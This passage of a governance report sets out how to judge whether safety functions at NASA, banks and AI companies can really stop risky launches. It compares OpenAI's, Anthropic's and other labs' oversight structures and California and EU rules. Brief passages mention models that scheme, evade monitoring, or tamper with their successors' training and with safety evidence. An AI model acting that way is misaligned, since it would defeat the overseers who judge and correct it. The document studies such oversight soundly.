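A company can give its safety function a power that looks strong but define the trigger so narrowly that the power never applies. It can also change who exercises the power. In 1981 NASA set up a panel of people from its safety organisations to review hazards on the shuttle. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* describes how the shuttle programme first sent advisers to the panel, then members, then leaders. By 2000 the programme's people outnumbered the safety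 engineers, and someone from the programme chaired the panel, against NASA's own rules. The panel could no longer review familiar problems, such as the falling foam that later destroyed Columbia. An assessor should therefore compare today's charter and membership with those of five years ago.

A company may break even a well-written rule. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

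### Trace one decision from first warning to outcome

The assessor should choose which decision to examine, because the company will offer its best one. It should be one in which managers had a deadline, badly wanted to go ahead and had received at least one warning. The assessor then finds the earliest sign of that warning in emails, test logs or fault reports, and notes who received it, when, and what they did.

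*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that would make it easier to tell an effective safety function from a ceremonial one. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The list is sensible, though three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have a professional interest in the idea.

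The best evidence that a safety function is effective is an objection dated before the decision and a plan that changed because of it. A written rejection with reasons is also fairly good evidence, since even an effective function will lose some arguments. A company can fake the record by logging objections after the decision, or by collecting trivial ones that managers will readily accept. The assessor should therefore read the original messages and ask how much delay or expense each change caused. The official log is not enough, since NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch.

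If nobody has ever objected to anything, the assessor can ask for a drill in which a junior employee raises a concern and the company has to halt real work. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The U.S. Department of Justice suggests the smaller test of following a report to the company's hotline from start to finish. A drill shows that the procedure works, but managers who know it is a drill may be much more patient than they would be the day before a launch.

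### Compare what the function knew with what the decision-maker heard

The assessor compares the specialists' last working assessment with the paper that went to the board or the chief executive, and checks what happened to each important finding. For example, the specialists may have written that two of five tests had failed for unknown reasons, while the board read that testing was "largely complete" and approved a launch that the specialists might have opposed.

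A board paper that still includes the bad news and the uncertainty is good evidence that a safety function is effective. Private meetings between the directors and the head of the function also help, and prosecutors ask how often these happen and whether senior managers sit in. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that part-time directors depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. He wants internal auditors to tell the board how far it can trust the company's risk reports. They would also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether people follow the company's safety framework or only tick boxes, because a pause costs so much that everyone has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. He accepts that senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors.

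A company can technically inform its board of a risk by putting the warning deep in a long report, where directors may miss it. The assessor can check for this by asking a few directors to say, without consulting their papers, what worried the safety staff most. Specialists may also tone down their own reports before anyone asks them to, so the assessor should read early drafts and ask the specialists why the wording changed. It also matters which findings the safety staff checked themselves, since the auditors at Davis-Besse had accepted what the engineers told them without checking it.

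### Examine overrulings, vacancies, budget and departures

In a healthy company, overrulings of the safety function are rare, and someone senior to the manager responsible for the schedule signs them and gives reasons. Waivers need the same scrutiny because they accumulate. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 3,222 of the shuttle's critical items had waivers when Columbia was lost, and more than 36 per cent of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. A company can keep its count of overrulings at zero by persuading objectors to withdraw. On paper, NASA overruled nobody before the Challenger launch, because Thiokol had changed its recommendation.

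The assessor should ask how long each senior safety post has been empty and what the company launched during that time. A post should count as empty if its acting head has another full-time job.

A growing safety budget can be misleading, because a company can relabel existing staff as safety staff or refuse the safety team the one thing it needs, such as computer time for tests. A list of the team's refused requests, with the reasons, is more useful. The U.S. Department of Justice also asks prosecutors to compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risk.

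**Departures.** People leave for many reasons, so turnover alone means little. The assessor should compare it with turnover in other departments and look for resignations soon after a dispute. Former staff are often the best witnesses, though some have grievances. If severance terms stop them from talking, the assessor should ask the company to release them for an interview and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

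### Why a clean record proves little

When accidents are rare, even a useless safety function will often have a clean record. Suppose each launch has a 1 per cent chance of disaster under an effective function and 2 per cent under a ceremonial one. The chance of 40 safe launches in a row is then 67 per cent under the first and 45 per cent under the second. A clean record is therefore only 1.5 times as likely under the effective function, although that function halves the risk of each launch.

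A clean record may also include near misses, in which chance helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss much like the successful one, and both very differently from the one who failed.

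Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect later choices. In one experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Lowering that estimate could have been reasonable, since a system that survives several near misses may be sturdier than it looked. Managers with real launches may be more careful than people in experiments, but the history of the O-rings suggests otherwise.

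Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time. An assessor should therefore read how the company writes up its near misses, since the same event can be described as "the backup worked as designed" or "only the backup was left."

The number of near-miss reports is ambiguous too. According to Design World, a study of uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over other goals such as efficiency. A fall in reports might therefore mean that leaders are putting less emphasis on safety.

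An accident doesn't prove that a safety function is ceremonial. Prosecutors don't treat one offence as proof that a compliance programme is generally ineffective.

### What a count of delays can show

Delays are more common than accidents, so an assessor can learn more from them. Suppose a hypothetical safety function has reviewed 40 launches. Assume that an effective function delays 10 per cent of launches, a ceremonial one delays 1 per cent, and the launches are independent.

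The chance of no delays in 40 launches is 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015 for the effective function and 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669 for the ceremonial one. A record with no delays therefore favours "ceremonial" by about 45 to 1. For exactly two delays, there are 780 possible pairs of launches, so the chance is 780 × 0.1² × 0.9³⁸ = 0.142 for the effective function. The same calculation gives 0.053 for the ceremonial one, so a record with two delays favours "effective" by about 2.7 to 1.

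The result changes a lot if managers withdraw weak proposals before review because they expect the safety staff to object. An effective function might then delay only 3 per cent of the launches it reviews.

| Delays in 40 reviews | Ceremonial (1%) | Effective (10%) | Effective, weak proposals withdrawn early (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.669 | 0.015 | 0.296 |
| One | 0.270 | 0.066 | 0.366 |
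| Two | 0.053 | 0.142 | 0.221 |

If there are early withdrawals, the absence of delays favours "ceremonial" over "effective" by only about 2.3 to 1. An assessor who initially thought the function nine times more likely to be effective than ceremonial should still think it effective, by about 4 to 1. Without early withdrawals, the same assessor should think it ceremonial, by about 5 to 1.

A company with no delays will say that its managers fix problems early. The assessor can test this by asking for proposals that managers withdrew or changed after talking to safety staff, with drafts from before and after. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. Many stops may mean that the safety staff are alert, or that the teams they review are doing poor work. A company can also easily fake delays by recording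 two-hour postponements that nobody minded, so the only delays worth counting are those that made it give up something it wanted.

### Formal authority and informal influence

After the Columbia accident, congressional staff asked David Woods, an American safety researcher, how to design a safety organisation. His answer became *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012), which describes the problem of "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff raise doubts that hold up the work (the cold water), but when managers ask how to fix the problem within their budget and schedule, the safety staff have little to offer (the empty gun), so over time managers stop involving them.

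Formal authority can stop a launch no matter who the manager is, even a hostile one. But it can't make an engineer mention a doubt in the first month of a project, when the design is still easy to change. Informal influence can, and it probably accounts for most of the good a safety function does on ordinary days. It is least reliable when a launch matters so much to a manager that trust won't change the decision.

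A company can remove a safety function's formal authority by amending a charter, but that authority can also fade because nobody dares to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Informal influence can disappear after a few false alarms or a change of manager. Woods warns that managers who feel threatened may keep safety staff away from real decisions and busy with irrelevant counts. A place in senior management doesn't prevent this, because the staff can still lose touch with the work.

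Woods wants a safety organisation to be independent, involved, informed and informative, and admits that these aims conflict. His main remedy is to give the safety staff money from outside the normal chain of command, which they can spend on helping other teams, for example by training them to deal with anomalies. He bases this proposal on accidents and not on a trial, but the money would at least give the safety staff something to offer other teams.

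A safety function's influence and its written powers make each other more useful. People take a friendly warning more seriously when they know an order could follow, and safety staff who hear about problems early rarely need to give the order. If a function relies on influence, the assessor should ask what would happen if the executive who listens to it resigned. For one that relies on written powers, it is more useful to ask when an engineer last voluntarily sought its help.

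### Whether to give the function a veto

A veto is stop authority that a project's managers cannot override. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues for one. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was safe because it was incapable of scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims. The paper responds that tests of a model give no assurance that the company will resist economic pressure to weaken its controls, and concludes that there is no defence against that pressure without defined powers of escalation and veto. "No defence" is too strong, since laws and customers also restrain companies, but they often act after the launch.

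One objection is that safety functions slow releases. Schuett expects that internal auditors who found flaws in an AI company's risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, and notes that Alphabet's shares fell 9 per cent, or about $100 billion, after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But one bad demonstration doesn't show that delay is usually worthwhile. A company could better answer the objection by limiting the veto to a few actions it cannot undo and setting a deadline for settling each dispute.

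A veto may also make its holder too cautious, because a safety officer takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for a successful launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that people with too much personally at stake choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the officer on the evidence and reasoning at the time, allow a fast appeal, and let an emergency stop lapse unless an independent body extends it. These measures would help, but somebody still has to decide how much danger justifies a stop, and if the threshold is too low, the officer will block safe work.

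The objection that managers will stop feeling responsible is harder to answer. If the safety office can veto a launch, a manager may treat its silence as permission. A company can reduce this problem by letting the office block a launch but not approve it, so that the manager must still sign a statement that the launch is safe enough. But banks with chief risk officers had riskier derivatives, and one explanation was that other managers had relaxed, which could happen without any veto. The objection therefore also applies to weak safety functions, which may make managers relax without providing any protection.

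A narrow veto with a recorded override seems better than an unlimited veto or none. Only independent directors should be able to override it, after hearing from the officer who used it, and they should sign their reasons. Managers will then pressure the directors instead, and some directors will give in, but a later assessor will be able to see who did.

### A checklist for assessors

No single bad answer condemns a function, but bad answers in several rows are hard to explain away.

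| What to examine | Good evidence | How a company can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Written powers | Named holder, measurable trigger, limited override | Triggers that never apply; "may" instead of "will" |
| Changes over five years | Reasons for each change; safety staff still in charge | Same charter, but project managers take over the panel |
| One decision, chosen by the assessor | Objection dated before the decision; a costly change of plan | Objections logged afterwards, or only trivial ones |
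| What the decision-maker heard | Bad news and uncertainty intact; private meetings with directors | Warning buried in a long paper; drafts softened early |
| Overrulings and waivers | Few, signed by someone senior, regularly reviewed | Objectors persuaded to withdraw; old waivers left in place |
| Vacancies | Deputy with full powers; deadline for a successor | Acting head with another full-time job |
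| Budget | Short list of refused requests, with good reasons | Relabelled staff; money without access or equipment |
| Departures | Turnover like other departments'; former staff free to talk | Severance terms that buy silence |
| Delays and withdrawn proposals | Some that cost the company something it wanted | Brief postponements that nobody minded |
| Near misses | Frank reports that led to changes | Fewer reports, presented as greater safety |
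| Stop authority | Real use, or a drill with an outside observer | A rehearsed drill on work that nobody needs |

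## What safety functions at AI companies are empowered to do

The leading AI companies publish at least some of their rules, so an outsider can fill in the first row of that checklist, written powers. OpenAI's most important rules are in an agreement with the state of California. Anthropic's are mostly in its own policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 and has amended four times since. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less about who can stop what.

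### OpenAI: a committee that can halt a release

OpenAI consists of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for businesses that promise to balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments. Four clauses of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cover safety decisions and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

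- **Clause 8.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.
- **Clause 9.** The SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the company. A contract between the two gives it an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.
- **Clause 10.** The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair gets everything the company's directors regularly get, and any extra information they receive about safety. Zico Kolter held the post when OpenAI signed.
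- **Clause 11.** The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The risk officers at the failed banks lacked these powers. Washington Mutual's managers stopped sending its risk officer, Ronald Cathcart, board papers in advance. OpenAI's managers would break the agreement if they did the same to the committee's chair. Lehman's managers raised the bank's risk limit as they approached it. If OpenAI's managers loosened a threshold, the committee could still halt the release.

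The mission-only duty constrains directors less than it seems to, because it applies only once somebody has decided that a question is about safety and not, say, product timing. The mission, to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, is also broad enough that a director who believes a new model will speed up medical research can vote in good faith for an early release. The duty does prevent directors from openly citing the share price as a reason for their vote.

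A release is also the only thing Clause 11 explicitly lets the committee halt. The committee oversees development too, and "mitigation measures" might include pausing a training run or internal use of a model, but a manager who wanted to continue could argue that they don't.

Critics worry more about who sits on the boards. Fortune (2026) reported in June that nearly every director of the Foundation was also a director of the company. Fried, a critic quoted in the article, argued that the directors were no more constrained than in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. He did not expect anything reckless soon, but thought a structure had to work for decades and with less congenial people in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two Foundation directors,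 including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gives OpenAI a year to comply. Two is a small number if the other directors sit on both boards and have to supervise themselves. The California agreement also has no rule on who may remove the chair, or for what reasons.

The agreement also gives the committee no staff of its own. Clause 13 does require the company to lend the Foundation, free of charge, the people, models and tools it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could therefore get a test done even if managers thought it unnecessary, which Columbia's engineers could not. However, the people running the test would still depend on the company for their careers.

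OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the California Attorney General's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. This is closer to a nuclear licence condition than anything at another AI company, but the resemblance is limited. The Attorney General must be notified of changes to the committee's powers but cannot veto them. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major corporate changes, such as a change of control, but the clause doesn't cover model safety. Regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and senior staff are useful, but he has no staff stationed at the company.

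Most of the technical judgement happens below the SSC, in the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, this group of internal leaders reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's management appoints the group's members and can accept or reject their recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The people who know most about a model therefore have an advisory role, and part-time directors hold the power to overrule management. How well this works depends on what information the directors receive from staff.

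### Anthropic: an officer who approves releases

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives the company's Responsible Scaling Officer six main duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also receives reports of violations, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and oversees its implementation, including whether it has enough resources.

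Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The approval process has four steps.

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak arguments, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.
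4. They send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees elect most of the directors.

The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision after it has been made. However, both must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

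Anthropic's rule of sending internal feedback to its directors is a good one. The directors should see what the critics wrote as well as the polished report, whereas in the Challenger case nobody above Marshall's managers saw the engineers' objections. At least 200 employees also get the unredacted version, so many people could spot a misleading summary.

The officer's position is less secure. Anthropic's policy has no rules on who appoints the officer, who sets their pay, who can dismiss them, or what happens if they disagree with the chief executive. The officer also approves releases, and so may find it hard to criticise them later. For this reason, some banks let their chief risk officers veto loans but not vote to approve them.

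The same person receives complaints that the company has broken its policy. Anthropic has partly dealt with that conflict by letting staff report anonymously and go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company must investigate and keep a record, update the board every quarter on all reports, and notify it promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, but Anthropic itself decides whether a report is substantiated. It promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting policy that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is sensible because an unsure employee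 may ask a question long before making an accusation.

The February rewrite changed what the officer has to enforce. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it may still pause whenever it chooses. The officer can no longer cite a rule that requires a pause and has to persuade the chief executive that one is wise.

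### The Trust, before and after the flotation

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The two later versions kept these provisions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish what they like apart from confidential material. But they get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will usually arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

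The Trust's larger power is over the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, insulated from any financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. They elect four of the seven, but a vacancy can remove that majority. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, showed that one of the Trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. A vacancy had also weakened a safeguard at Silicon Valley Bank.

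Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), the seven co-founders would together receive one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) confirms from the final prospectus that this share decides the election of three directors but not the four whom the Trust elects. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote out a board that delays a profitable model. The founders' share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trust's share has no end date.

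The Trust has less control than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Employees other than the founders receive shares that let them vote on a few matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They might do so to protect safety, which is why many staff joined, but they also own stock.

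Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Of its four current members, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one studies physics at Harvard, and one is Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Bernanke has seen what happens when risk officers fail, and the physicist can read a test report. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the evidence from banks suggests that at least one overseer should understand the product well enough to question the chief executive about it.

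Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. It has not adopted OpenAI's rule that directors must set aside financial interests when deciding safety questions. Experts quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

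### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, developers write a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous ability. Internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. This gives the councils real power, but senior staff lead them, and no outside body backs a council that rejects a plan.

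In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing any model whose risk it rated "critical", and to hold back any model rated "high" until safeguards had reduced the risk. A leadership team reviews the evidence and decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework doesn't give anyone the separate job of opposing a release.

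xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that it intended to name a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Staff can report breaches anonymously. In the three lines model a risk owner belongs to the first line, and xAI did not describe a second.

| | Who appoints | Who can remove | Stop authority | Staff | Outside backing |
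|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Foundation's board (SSC); management (advisory group) | No published rule for the SSC's chair | SSC can halt a release | Company must lend staff to the Foundation | Agreement with California; commitments to Delaware |
| **Anthropic** | No published rule for the officer; trustees choose new trustees | No published rule for the officer | Officer and chief executive decide jointly; board and Trust must approve in one case | Company specialists; outside reviewers if the Trust asks | Trust elects four of seven directors |
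| **Google DeepMind** | Management | Management | Councils approve response plans | Company specialists | None specific to the company |
| **Meta** | Management | Management | Leadership team can withhold approval | Company specialists | None specific to the company |
| **xAI** | Management | Management | No separate holder | Risk owners in the business | None specific to the company |

The table leaves out laws, which apply to all five companies. The weakest protections in it are those against removal. Banks learned from cases like Paul Moore's to write down who can dismiss the head of risk, but none of the five companies has published an equivalent rule for the official closest to the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have put their protections one level up, among directors and trustees, who are harder to dismiss than an officer but know less about what is happening in the company.

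### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers these functions more fully than any other American law. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover internal governance and the dangers of using a model inside the company. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

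A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. An American nuclear operator, by contrast, needs its regulator's permission before it weakens its quality programme. The fine is tiny compared with the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sale, according to Zinner, so publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

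SB 53 protects some staff well. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In a dispute over a dismissal, the company faces the same burden of proof as an American nuclear operator. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell officers and directors about reports at least quarterly.

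SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who happens to find a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Unlike the nuclear rule, SB 53 does not extend to contractors like the one that employed Roger Boisjoly.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, adds less on this subject. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required companies to name senior staff responsible for compliance, and the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. The amended act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It gives AI staff no special protection, though New York's general labour law already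 protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

The European Union goes furthest on internal structure. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assign four responsibilities:

- overseeing the risk, typically a job for a board committee
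- owning it, for the executives who run the work
- supporting and monitoring, for someone like a chief risk officer
- assurance, for someone like a head of internal audit

Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a safety team cannot test a large model. The code encourages companies to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who go to the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

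The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act. Meta must meet the Act's requirements by means other than the code. The code lets each company decide, among other things, who appoints the risk officer and whether that officer can stop anything. A company could fill all four roles with people who never object. Neither the code nor the two state laws gives an internal safety official a veto.

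### Proposals to borrow more

The four roles in the European code are close to the three lines that Schuett proposed for AI companies. Assurance is the most valuable part. The Responsible Scaling Policy already provides for a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the check expressly excludes the quality of the results. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett later proposed could go further, because it would work at the company all year and could examine whether the tests were hard enough. It would need people who can run such tests, who are scarce and expensive. If all of them work in the second line, the auditors will end up taking the second line's staff at their word, as the auditors at Davis-Besse did with the engineers.

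An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggested protections like those of independent government agencies. Their heads have traditionally served fixed terms and could be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, so a president could not replace them over a decision he or she disliked. An AI company could fill the empty column in the table by giving its head of safety a five-year term, a budget set in advance, and a rule that only independent directors may end the term early, for stated reasons.

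Agencies get their independence from statutes that courts enforce, whereas a company's board can change the company's own rules. Even statutes may not be enough. The president dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause. A fixed term for a company's safety officer would offer stronger protection if it were written into an agreement like OpenAI's with California, so that the company could not quietly shorten it during a dispute. A fixed term would also make it harder to remove a poor officer, and companies will appoint some in a new field. A shorter term of two or three years, renewable only by the independent directors, seems a reasonable place to start.

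Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but their fellow trustees, not the company, decide whether to renew them. Short terms therefore weaken this protection less than they would for an officer who depended on the chief executive.

In a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and outside evaluators working in the labs. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the other rules to apply to the whole industry.

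Evaluators would see the work as it happens without having a career at the company, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Neither state law provides for anyone in that role. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they are no more independent than consultants. Anthropic's standard for outside reviewers is a useful guide because it rules out teams whose income depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Few qualified teams can meet that standard today, which is an argument for paying evaluators from public money or a levy on all the companies. Evaluators would also need a right to see the internal models and monitoring records, and they would need to report to someone with legal power.

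### How well the comparison holds

Some of these ideas work less well at AI companies than at banks, space agencies and nuclear plants, partly because nobody agrees on what counts as safe AI. A nuclear inspector can compare a weld with a published standard. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

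Nuclear-style quality assurance works badly without an agreed standard, because the checker has nothing firm to check against. Procedural rules can still work. For example, managers can write down why they rejected advice, as British nuclear operators must. The burden of proof needs adjusting, however. A rule against launching outside tested conditions would have kept Challenger on the ground because of the cold, but every new AI model is outside tested conditions in some way, so the same rule would stop all of them. An objector should have to name a particular new ability, such as evading the company's monitoring, and managers should then have to show that their safeguards can cope with it.

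AI also has little accident history. If 30 major releases have passed without a catastrophe, and each had the same chance of causing one, that chance could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. At that level, 30 releases in a row would pass without a catastrophe one time in 20 (0.905³⁰ = 0.05). Even this weak reassurance assumes that the next model is like the last 30, and it will be more capable. AI companies therefore cannot do what banks do and calibrate their safety functions on past losses. They can still write up near misses, and an assessor can count the releases delayed by objections.

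**Shares.** Many AI staff own shares in their company, including people who evaluate its models. At the offer price of $83, a safety researcher with 20,000 Anthropic shares would lose $166,000 if a cancelled release cut the price by a tenth. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder has about 240 million shares, so the same fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million if we exclude the 80 per cent they have pledged to give away. Shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and a catastrophe could cost the rest of the world far more than the value of the whole company.

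The banking rule that nobody's pay should depend on what they check also applies to AI companies, which need it more than banks do. It is awkward to apply because a safety researcher without shares might earn a fraction of what a colleague makes. A company could make up the difference in cash or in a broad fund of other companies' shares. Anthropic already bars its trustees and outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. Its policy sets no such condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has more say over ordinary releases than they do.

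An AI model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas a space shuttle posed no danger to astronauts while it was in its hangar. Anthropic describes how models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors or tamper with the evidence that people use to judge their safety. A veto over releases would come too late to prevent this. Anthropic's officer also approves development decisions, but if the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public, the policy allows it 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use throughout. SB 53 requires companies to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

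Stop authority is still worth borrowing, but it should begin earlier, when a company first lets a strong new model work by itself on important systems. NASA's practice of putting specialists inside a project but funding them from outside it may be even more useful in AI, because much of the danger is in everyday work that no release committee sees.

Competition is the reason companies most often give for not waiting. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. NASA, by contrast, could have delayed Challenger without fearing that a competitor would launch a more dangerous shuttle.

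The strength of this argument depends on whether one company's release replaces another's. Suppose a careful company's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 4 per cent chance. If the careful release keeps the rival's model off the market, it cuts the risk from 4 per cent to 2. If the rival releases anyway, the chance that at least one of the two causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or 5.9 per cent, and the careful company would have done better to wait. Releasing might still bring it influence or money for research, but those benefits are harder to measure and easy to exaggerate. Every company can make the same argument about the others, and managers who want to launch have a reason to believe it. Anthropic is right to send such cases to its board and the Trust. It would be better if somebody outside the company also had to agree, because the trustees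 rely mostly on the company for information about its rivals.

AI companies could borrow most of these practices without falling behind competitors. Giving the safety officer a fixed term, a private meeting with directors and pay that doesn't depend on the share price would not delay a model. Only a halt would cause delay, and a company can limit it by setting a deadline for settling each dispute. Longer pauses need a rule that also binds rivals, which no internal safety function can provide.

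## How AI companies' safety functions have acted under pressure

Most of the evidence on how these functions act when a release or a test is at stake concerns OpenAI, because a lawsuit, a break-in and a cancelled model have made some of its decisions public. Outsiders can see less of what happens at Anthropic, and almost nothing at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### OpenAI in 2024

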